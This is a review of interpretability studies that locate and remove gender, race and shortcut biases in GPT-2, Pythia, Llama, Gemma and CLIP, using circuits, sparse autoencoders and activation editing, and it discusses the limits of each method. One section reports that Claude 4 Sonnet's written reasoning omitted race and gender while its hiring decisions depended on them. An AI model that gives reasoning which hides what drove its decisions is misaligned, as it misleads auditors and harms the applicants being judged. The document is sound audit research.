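Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, using edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 (about 6.5 billion parameters). For gender, they put 320 professions into sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", and used "broadcaster" as the replacement because the models' predictions for it were the most neutral. For nationality, they used prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities, with "Emirati" as the neutral case. They then added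 up the probabilities of the male words (for gender) or positive words (for nationality) among the model's ten most likely next words.

The researchers conclude that both biases are highly localised. In GPT-2 Small, most of the important connections were in layers 2 to 6, but in Llama 2 they were in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, which is 14 of its 32 layers. To reduce the bias measure by more than 90%, the researchers had to ablate the top 40% of connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 (more than 600,000 connections in Llama 2) and about 60% in GPT-2 Large. Ablating so much of a model is likely to disrupt its predictions generally, which can by itself lower the probability of positive words. Ablating an equal number of random connections would show how much of the drop is specific to bias. The evidence better supports an uneven distribution of bias than a small "bias circuit".

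The most important connections also changed with the wording. Adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" hardly alters the meaning, but the connections for the two versions had little in common. For gender, the connections overlapped substantially between "did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "did a miracle, and everyone praised", even though the meaning had changed. The connections for nationality and gender barely overlapped.

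Training the models further, either on text that linked every nationality with positive words or on Shakespeare, also noticeably changed which connections were important. The Shakespeare training did this without changing the bias itself. An auditor therefore can't assume that a circuit found before a model update still applies afterwards.

Overlap is an imperfect measure of whether the mechanism has changed, though. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category a thing belongs to. The two circuits shared 58% of the components that appeared in either, yet the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. Errors in the gradient estimates may also have made the connections look less stable than they are. A more direct test would be to measure the faithfulness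 of the circuit found with one wording on the other wording.

Chandna and colleagues then tried to reduce bias by changing far fewer connections: the top 400 in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2. They replaced the activations on these connections with those from an altered input, and tested the models on two other tasks. One was judging whether sentences are acceptable English, and the other was identifying names of people, places and organisations. These are the results for the connections found with the first wording of each prompt:

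| Model | Bias targeted | Change in bias | Change in acceptability score | Change in name recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | Nationality | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | Gender | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| Llama 2 | Nationality | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama 2 | Gender | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

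In GPT-2 Small, reducing nationality bias by about a third also lowered the model's score on sentence acceptability by more than a fifth, so many of the connections evidently serve other functions too. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, so an auditor who tested only one wording would have been wrong about the other. In GPT-2 Large, the intervention increased nationality bias by 8.9% with the first wording but reduced it by 71.3% when the prompt began with "As expected,".

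### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created a shortcut themselves, so unlike the researchers in these studies, they knew in advance what the search should find. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative and planted actors' names in some of the training reviews so that a name predicted the label.

The planted names appeared in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3% (the paper mistakenly gives 0.03%). This was enough to create a strong shortcut. When the researchers added misleading names to test reviews, such as adding a name associated with negative reviews to a positive review, accuracy fell by 33 percentage points.

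Path patching then traced the effect of the names through the model to the first MLP layer and a few late attention heads, chiefly 11.2, along with 10.10 and 10.6. These heads are in the last two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, which are numbered from 0.

The first MLP layer is the less informative part of this finding because it matters for many tasks in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that it was the only MLP layer whose removal by itself seriously harmed the model's choice between "Mary" and "John", and Hanna and colleagues also found it essential to several circuits. It probably carries the actor's name along with most other information about the text. The late heads are better candidates for where the model turns a name into a label. Eshuijs and colleagues found that these heads attend to the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the complete review, which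 the researchers describe as a premature decision that bypasses the analysis of context.

Restoring the circuit's activations brought back 57% of the names' effect in one class and 69% in the other. The circuit therefore carries much of the shortcut, but not all of it.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used these heads to look for shortcuts that an auditor doesn't already know about. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, starts from the heads that push the model towards a label and traces this push back to the words that caused it. This works because a head's output is a weighted sum of information from the positions it attends to. If an actor's name accounts for much of the push towards "negative", the auditor can use counterfactual pairs to test whether the name is a shortcut. The researchers evaluated the method alongside two established ways of scoring input words, integrated gradients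 and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered versions of a text. They found their method effective at detecting shortcuts.

Finally, they switched off the heads connected with the shortcut. Misleading names had reduced accuracy by about 30 points in this test, but with the heads off, the reduction was about 6 points. Accuracy can recover by more than the circuit's share of the effect because the model gives the right label as soon as the rest of the review outweighs the name, even if the name still has some influence.

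This is stronger evidence than a ranking of heads alone, because the researchers knew the shortcut existed, found a route for it and greatly weakened it by blocking that route. But the model was small and the cue was simple, and the most important heads differed between the models they trained. The number 11.2 identifies a head in one classifier, so an auditor of another model has to repeat the search, even if that model has the same design and the same shortcut.

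## Interpreting components and removing the ones that should not matter

Locating a component shows that it affects the answer, but not whether it should. A head that pushes a hiring model towards "No" may respond to the applicant's name or to a missing qualification. The auditor has to find out which before deciding whether to remove it.

### Reading a component

To find out what a component responds to, auditors usually start by running the model on a large amount of ordinary text and collecting the passages where the component is most active. They then ablate it to see how it affects the output, recording which next words become more or less likely.

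Marks and colleagues examined their biography classifier this way. One sparse autoencoder feature was most active on female-related words in biographies of women, and it made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). They judged the first feature irrelevant to a person's profession and the second relevant.

The examples that activate a component most strongly can suggest a broader concept than the one it detects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examines a feature in Gemma-2-9B described as "mentions of living rooms". The feature picked out English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most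 active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so it detected the English phrase rather than any mention of a living room. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent women might respond only to English pronouns, and ablating it would leave other signs of gender in place.

Reading features one by one is slow, so researchers often have a language model describe them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses GPT-4o-mini for this. GPT-4o-mini reads passages with the activating words highlighted and writes a description of the feature. It then gets 14 unmarked passages, four that activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions. Since a random passage rarely activates a given feature, always answering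 "no" would be right about 71% of the time, and a score of 80% is only about nine percentage points better than that.

Some automatic descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified items connected with Italy almost perfectly, with a score of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The human raters who described features for Marks and colleagues also made mistakes, often naming a topic, such as politics, and overlooking grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. An auditor should treat a description as a hypothesis and check it on new examples, including some that almost fit it.

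### Splitting activations into features

Most of these examples involve features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation *x* as a sum:

*x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)*

Each *vᵢ* is the direction of one feature, and *fᵢ(x)* measures how active that feature is on this input. The vector *b* is the same for every input. The last term, *ε(x)*, is the error, which is whatever the features do not reproduce.

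Marks and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as there are numbers in *x*. They trained it to reproduce *x* accurately, with a penalty on the total activation of its features so that only a small fraction of them would be active at once. To ablate a feature, an auditor sets its *fᵢ(x)* to zero, adds up the remaining terms, including the error, and runs the rest of the model on the result.

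The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects on the biography classifier averaged 81.5, the neurons with the largest effects averaged 36.0, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other readers might have given different scores.

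The error term is the part of the activation that the auditor can't read. In this study, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues treated it as an extra component of the circuit, which lets an auditor measure how much it affects the answer. But the auditor still doesn't know whether it carries information about gender, profession or both. Any information about gender in the error term stays in the model even after the auditor ablates every gender feature.

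An error that accounts for little of the variance in an activation can also have a large effect on the model's output. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream in a test on subject–verb agreement, they severely disrupted the model. An auditor who lists the features in a circuit should therefore report how much of the effect passes through the error terms.

### Removing features by hand

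Marks and colleagues used these features to repair their classifier, which had learned gender instead of profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses. They called their method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Find the features that affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
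3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data.

The classifier consisted of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and a linear classifier that received Pythia's activations averaged over the words of each biography. The researchers trained only the linear part.

The circuit was found by using integrated gradients to estimate how the classifier's answers would change if each feature's activation were zero. This method requires no counterfactual pairs. Of the circuit's 67 features, many detected gendered pronouns or names, and a few detected words related to nursing or to science and academia.

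The researchers read all 67, using passages from a large collection of general text called The Pile and the words that each feature made more or less likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant and set their activations to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives the results, along with those of several alternatives:

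| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by hand (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
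| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. The original classifier misclassified about three in four biographies in its worst group. Ablating the 55 features removed almost all of its dependence on gender, and then retraining its linear part brought its average accuracy to the level of a classifier trained on balanced data.

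Most methods for removing a shortcut need labelled examples in which the shortcut and the right answer disagree, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT doesn't need them because a person reads the features and decides which to remove. Balanced labels were used only to measure the result. Retraining on the original biased biographies didn't bring the shortcut back, since the activations that reached the linear classifier no longer contained much information about gender.

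The researchers also used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that most affected gender predictions. Ablating these features gave the same profession accuracy as ablating the ones chosen by human judgement, but a lower worst-group accuracy.

However, the test was small and favourable. Pythia-70M is a thousandth the size of Chinchilla, the task had only two classes, and a person could read the whole circuit. The researchers had created the shortcut, so they knew what to expect, and pronouns and first names are easy to recognise as signs of gender. A feature that responds to one hospital's style of note-taking would be much harder to identify as a shortcut. Without balanced data, an auditor would also have no direct way to confirm that the repair had worked.

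A simpler method achieved much of the same improvement. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trained a classifier only on how similar each biography's activations were to those of each keyword. It reached 83.3% accuracy without a sparse autoencoder or balanced labels. However, the auditor must list in advance what should matter. Recognising what should not matter, as SHIFT requires, may be easier when the task is hard to describe in a few words.

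### Automating the removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing sparse autoencoders. They train a biased classifier as before, then train a probe to predict the unwanted cue, such as gender. They ablate the features that contribute most to the probe's predictions and measure the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

*S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)*

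*A_biased* is the accuracy before ablation, *A_ablated* is the accuracy afterwards, and *A_oracle* is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and 1 means it closed the whole gap between the biased classifier and the oracle. For the original SHIFT experiment without retraining, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. For the 55 neurons, it gives 0.44.

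Automating SHIFT removes the need for a human to read the features, but it also loses the method's main advantage. Training a gender probe requires gender labels, so someone must already suspect that gender is the shortcut. The score measures how cleanly an autoencoder separates gender from profession, not whether an auditor reading the features would have noticed the problem.

Karvonen and colleagues applied this test and several others to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. They used four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the unwanted cue. In the main comparison they ablated 20 features, few enough for a person to reasonably inspect.

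As the number of features increased from about 4,000 to 65,000, automatic descriptions of individual features generally became more accurate, but most types of autoencoder became worse at removing the cue. This is probably because a larger autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow ones. It can also leave gaps in the broad feature, a problem called feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S may be active on 95% of them and miss the rest because more specific features are active on those words instead. An auditor could therefore ablate a clearly labelled feature for women while narrower features still carry the same information.

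In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size and removed the cue better than other types. They did not show this advantage in the smaller Pythia-160M. Results also depend on the kind of text. Ablating features has worked poorly on clinical notes, and some researchers edit activations along a single direction instead.

### Whether auditors need sparse autoencoders

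A shortcut may be easy to find with simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. One feature distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The researchers therefore checked the last token of every text and found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A detector trained on this dataset could do well without learning how the two kinds of writing differ.

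The researchers then reached the same conclusion without the autoencoder. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on the language model's activations and ran it on 2.8 million tokens from The Pile. They read its strongest examples, as they would for a feature, and saw that it was most active on punctuation.

The result was similar on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature that responded to bad grammar was active on many ungrammatical sentences that had been mislabelled as grammatical. An ordinary classifier exposed the same errors, although the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Across 113 datasets, classifiers built from features rarely beat the best ordinary ones.

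These findings weaken the case for using sparse autoencoders to notice a shortcut more than the case for using them to remove one. An ordinary classifier gives a single direction that combines everything it relies on, so in the biography task it would mix gender with profession. SHIFT worked because the features separated the two well enough for a person to remove gender and keep profession. Kantamneni and colleagues also see this ability to find several independent features as a possible advantage of autoencoders.

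*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions a different part of the argument for autoencoders, the belief that neurons are too hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues had tried SHIFT with neurons and given up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and also to sentences containing capital letters or numbers. Their grammar tests seemed to confirm that neurons were a poor choice, since fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

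According to Arora and colleagues, comparisons of this kind used the wrong numbers. An MLP layer first computes the activations of many neurons, applying a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies treated each number in this final vector as a neuron. Because each of those numbers blends many neurons, there is little reason to expect it to have a clear meaning of its own.

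Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing step. On the same grammar tasks, now in Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the mixed outputs. Sparse autoencoders still did somewhat better until the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which traces a model's output back through its layers. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Unlike sparse autoencoders, neurons need no extra training and leave no error term.

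To see whether people could interpret such circuits, the researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and selected 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead of Austin.

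This shows that some neurons have understandable roles, but because these examples were selected, we don't know how many of the other 234 do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their main comparison also measured the size of circuits for grammar, not whether a reader can tell gender neurons from profession neurons. Repeating SHIFT with their choice of neurons would test that directly. Until someone does, auditors have good reason to try neurons, and to compare them with autoencoder features if a suitable autoencoder is available.

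### Switching off background heads in an image model

Attention heads can be easier to interpret in image models that also process text. CLIP, which is trained to match images with their captions, maps images and text to vectors in a shared space. It classifies an image by choosing the class description with the closest vector. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this space to label heads with words.

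The vector for an image is a sum of contributions from CLIP's layers, and the last four attention layers supply most of it. For each head in those layers, the researchers collected its contributions across many images. They compared these with 3,498 short descriptions, most written by ChatGPT, and selected the description that accounted for the most variation. They then subtracted that variation and repeated the search to find up to 60 descriptions per head. The top results for one head included "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so that head appeared to respond to location. Other heads responded to colours, shapes or the number of objects, and some had no clear role.

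They tested these labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. CLIP often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, and a landbird on water for a waterbird. The researchers read the descriptions, picked out every head that seemed to respond to location, and replaced its direct contribution with an average. As a comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table shows the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background:

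| CLIP model | Unchanged | Location heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smallest) | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 (largest) | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Ablating the location heads helped most in every model, so the labels contained useful information. But the best random ablation raised the middle model's accuracy by 10 points, which means an improvement alone doesn't prove a label is right. In the largest model, accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because background information still reached the answer by other routes. The ablation changed only the heads' direct contributions, not what they passed to later layers.

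A head that responds to the background could also have a legitimate use. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads behind the mistakes without labelling heads by hand. Using only images with misleading backgrounds, they compared the heads' contributions on images CLIP got wrong with those on images it got right. Heads with a larger share of the contribution on the wrong images probably carried the shortcut, while those with a larger share on the right images probably carried information about the bird.

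Yeo and colleagues found that the heads behind CLIP's original mistakes encoded the link between background and bird more than the background itself. When the task was to name the background instead of the bird, a different head contributed most. Ablating the heads found in this second search greatly reduced CLIP's ability to name the background, whereas ablating the original heads reduced it much less. Ablating the original heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, as in "a landbird on ocean". It therefore seems possible to weaken the association while preserving most of CLIP's ability to identify birds and backgrounds.

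They found no such separation for gender. In a test on pictures of people at work, the same heads encoded gender and linked it to occupations. They suggest this may be because the background fills much of an image, while gender is a property of the person and takes up less of it. Ablating these heads to weaken a stereotype would also remove information about gender that other tasks might need.

The full method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5–50.3% to 71.3–74.6%, depending on the model. Part of the gain came from strengthening the heads that carried information about the bird, which helped more than ablation in the experiments. The method also requires identifying the images with misleading backgrounds, using either labels or CLIP's own predictions. Unlike SHIFT, it can't be used when every available example has the usual background.

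### What removal costs

Yeo and colleagues also tried ablating hand-labelled heads, following Gandelsman and colleagues. On Waterbirds this again helped all three models, though the middle one reached only 61.8%, so the size of the gain depends on details of the set-up. They then turned to CounterAnimal, a dataset of 45 kinds of animals, and tested the models on photographs with unusual backgrounds. These are images on which ignoring the background ought to help. Instead, ablating the hand-labelled heads lowered accuracy in every model:

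| CLIP model | Unchanged | Hand-labelled heads ablated | Yeo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| ViT-L-14 | 66.1% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| ViT-H-14 | 72.7% | 71.4% | 73.8% |

Ablating the heads that Yeo and colleagues had selected on Waterbirds did no harm here, but the gains were about one point at most. Ablation removes all of a head's roles, while the head's label describes only the most prominent one. The losses may have occurred because the location heads also carry information about the animals, which matters more with 45 classes than with two.

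Language models carry the same risk. When Chandna and colleagues reduced nationality bias in GPT-2 Small, the model also became worse at unrelated tasks. In Llama, Arora and colleagues changed the activation of one neuron from the group for naming a capital, and could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions. If such a neuron also contributed to a bias, ablating it could make the model worse at ordinary geography questions.

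The SHIFT experiment could not reveal side effects of this kind, because Marks and colleagues used Pythia only to tell professors from nurses. The feature that promotes "husband" and "née" is irrelevant to that task, but a model that writes biographies needs it. Whether a component should matter depends on the task, so removing it is safer in a single-task classifier than in a general chatbot.

An auditor who removes components from a general model should test it before and after on unrelated tasks, and on tasks that legitimately use the same information, such as choosing the right pronoun for a person already described as a woman. The auditor should also compare the result with removing an equal number of random components. If removing the random ones reduces the bias at least as much, the auditor has no evidence that the chosen components were labeled correctly.

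## Auditing hiring and medical decisions for racial and gender bias

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the bias from language models that screened job applicants by editing the models' race and gender information, with little loss of performance. When Ahsan and Wallace ablated race features in models that read clinical notes, the bias hardly changed. Other studies of how models store race and gender help explain the difference.

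### Hiring bias that returned in realistic prompts

Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias in hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks checked this with 111 real résumés from IT workers, creating versions of the same résumés that signaled different races and genders through names and pronouns. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fair hiring. In this simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested.

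They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The anti-bias instructions stayed the same, but gaps of up to 12 points appeared. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

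Small changes to the prompt could remove the bias or bring it back. When the leading models had to write a short justification before answering, the racial gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts could have cleared a model that discriminates under another.

Acceptance rates may explain part of the difference between settings. The open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in the simple setting and 40% to 83% in the realistic one. A model that accepts almost everyone can have a preference for one group that rarely changes its decisions. Measuring the logit difference as well would help reveal such a preference.

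Whenever bias appeared, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with generally smaller gaps for gender. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements on Meta's careers page were responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those statements. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models from GPT-3.5 onwards on 24,024 matched pairs each, and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed across model generations. Only one model favoured names associated with white people, and it also favoured men's names. Training against discrimination may have overcorrected the newer models, but interview rates alone can't confirm this.

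Some small models still favor applicants with white-associated names. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave Gemma 2B invented university applications that differed only in the name. It admitted 62% of applicants with white-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names. An auditor therefore needs to test for bias in both directions.

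### Written reasoning that omits race and gender

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications of three biased models for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a scenario where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the model changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, with no acknowledgment of either attribute in its reasoning.

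In one example, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Its two explanations listed much the same strengths and criticised the résumé's format. For Williams, the model described the government IT experience as transferable and recommended an interview. For Baker, it counted the same government background against him, along with a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

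Models sometimes cite a candidate's race or gender in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the résumé dataset from Karvonen and Marks. Each model favoured women or Black candidates by roughly 3 to 5 points in at least one version of the test, while citing the cue in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In many other combinations of model and cue, the model cited the cue more often than that, so the researchers did not count the bias as hidden. Their definition of citing was broad and included statements that gender was not a factor. Any mention of race in the reasoning is worth investigating, but its absence is weak evidence that race had no effect.

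### Editing race and gender in every layer

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations using affine concept editing, which moves activations to a neutral point along a direction. They found the directions for race and gender using short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, then applied the edit to real résumés. This tested whether directions found in one setting would work in another.

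For each layer, and separately for race and gender, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on scenarios about both groups and average the activations over all token positions. This gives one average for each group, *r₁* and *r₂*.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation across the activations. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction *u*.
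3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction: *b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation *v* to that midpoint: *v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*.

The product *v·u* is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the average position is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.7 down by 0.7 and one at 1.2 up by 0.8, so both end up at 2. Later layers then can't use position along this direction to distinguish them. The rest of each activation stays the same.

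Setting the position to zero is simpler and worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is probably less disruptive because it lies between values the model normally produces.

After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the prompt included a description of General Motors and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. In the test that used college alumni networks instead of names, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Editing with directions found from other cues greatly reduced this preference too. The researchers regard this as their best evidence that the models were reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or academic focus.

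To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also recorded how the edit changed the share of all applicants that each model would interview in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
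| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group's rate to the level of the higher would raise the average by 6 points, but the average rose by 13.5. The edit must also have made the model more willing to interview candidates from the group it already favoured. In the simple setting, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

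Changing the information along these directions changed the models' decisions, which is evidence that the models used it. However, the experiment does not identify a circuit. The researchers edited every layer and token position at once, so the result can't show which attention heads carried information from the name to the decision, or which layers mattered most.

In one exploratory analysis, they used attribution patching to rank individual sparse autoencoder features in a layer about a quarter of the way through each model. Models with more race and gender features near the top of the ranking tended to be more biased in realistic settings. This could let an auditor predict a bias before finding a prompt that triggers it. However, the researchers had only a few models and many possible ways to analyse them, and they got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions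 would fail.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace ran two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on hospital discharge summaries and used sparse autoencoders to split the activations in a middle layer into features. They then trained a probe to predict each patient's recorded race from these features. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, so the probe usually had to rely on other clues.

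The researchers first had to correct the features' labels. Neuronpedia, a public library of feature descriptions, bases its labels on general text, and many were misleading for clinical notes. A feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was often active on heart valve replacements, and one labelled as highway development was active on "bypass" in notes about blood flow. The researchers had a larger language model write new descriptions from clinical passages. They still had to check these by hand, and found that a feature described as Russian ethnicity was also active on other ethnicities.

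In both models, the feature that best predicted race represented African-American ethnicity. It was active on the words "Black" and "African-American", and on mentions of conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with police. The researchers found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, a larger model from a different developer.

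To test whether the feature affects answers, they strengthened it while the models read 500 hospital summaries:

*new activation of the feature = old activation + α · highest activation of any feature on that input*

Each model had to state the patient's race and answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature increased the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

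This shows that the feature affects the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of race. Strengthening a feature that responds to both Black identity and incarceration may directly introduce ideas about crime. The comparison with white patients is also imperfect because the researchers found no feature specific to white people in the middle layers and used features from later layers instead.

They then ablated the feature and asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black, along with the effect of an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

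| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With instruction | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. It was much less effective on more realistic tasks, in which the models had to assess a patient's risk from hospital notes or decide whether to prescribe pain medication. For these tasks, as in SHIFT, Ahsan and Wallace ablated every feature in the layer that they had identified as related to race or ethnicity (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one). The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" changed by less than 3% on every task.

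That percentage measures how much the answers changed, not how much the racial bias shrank. The bias was the gap in results between the African-American and white copies of each note. Ablation had no effect on this gap in three of the five tests. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for uterine fibroids (from 0.51) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (from 0.18), or about a tenth and a sixth. Ablating race features in five consecutive layers did not meaningfully change the models' answers.

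An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, substantially reducing the gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine abuse test, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "Yes" for white patients. The instruction may also fail in more realistic prompts, as happened in the hiring tests with instructions that had worked in short prompts.

### Where models store gender and race

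*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses activation patching to study bias in OLMo-7B, an open model. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them female, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The researchers ran the model on "The patient is Male" and recorded the output of an MLP layer at the last word. They then inserted this output at the end of the disease's name while the model was writing about a new patient. In layer 18, this was ineffective at the activation's normal strength but made every patient male when the researchers at least doubled it.

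An activation recorded at "prostate", in a prompt about prostate cancer, had the same effect when scaled up. The researchers also inserted it into non-medical sentences that the model had continued with "she", such as "The nurse was fired because", and it changed the gender in 25 of 26 cases. The model evidently represents gender in a similar way across these topics. Because the researchers had to amplify the activation, the experiment shows that layer 18 can determine gender but doesn't show that the model normally relies on that layer alone.

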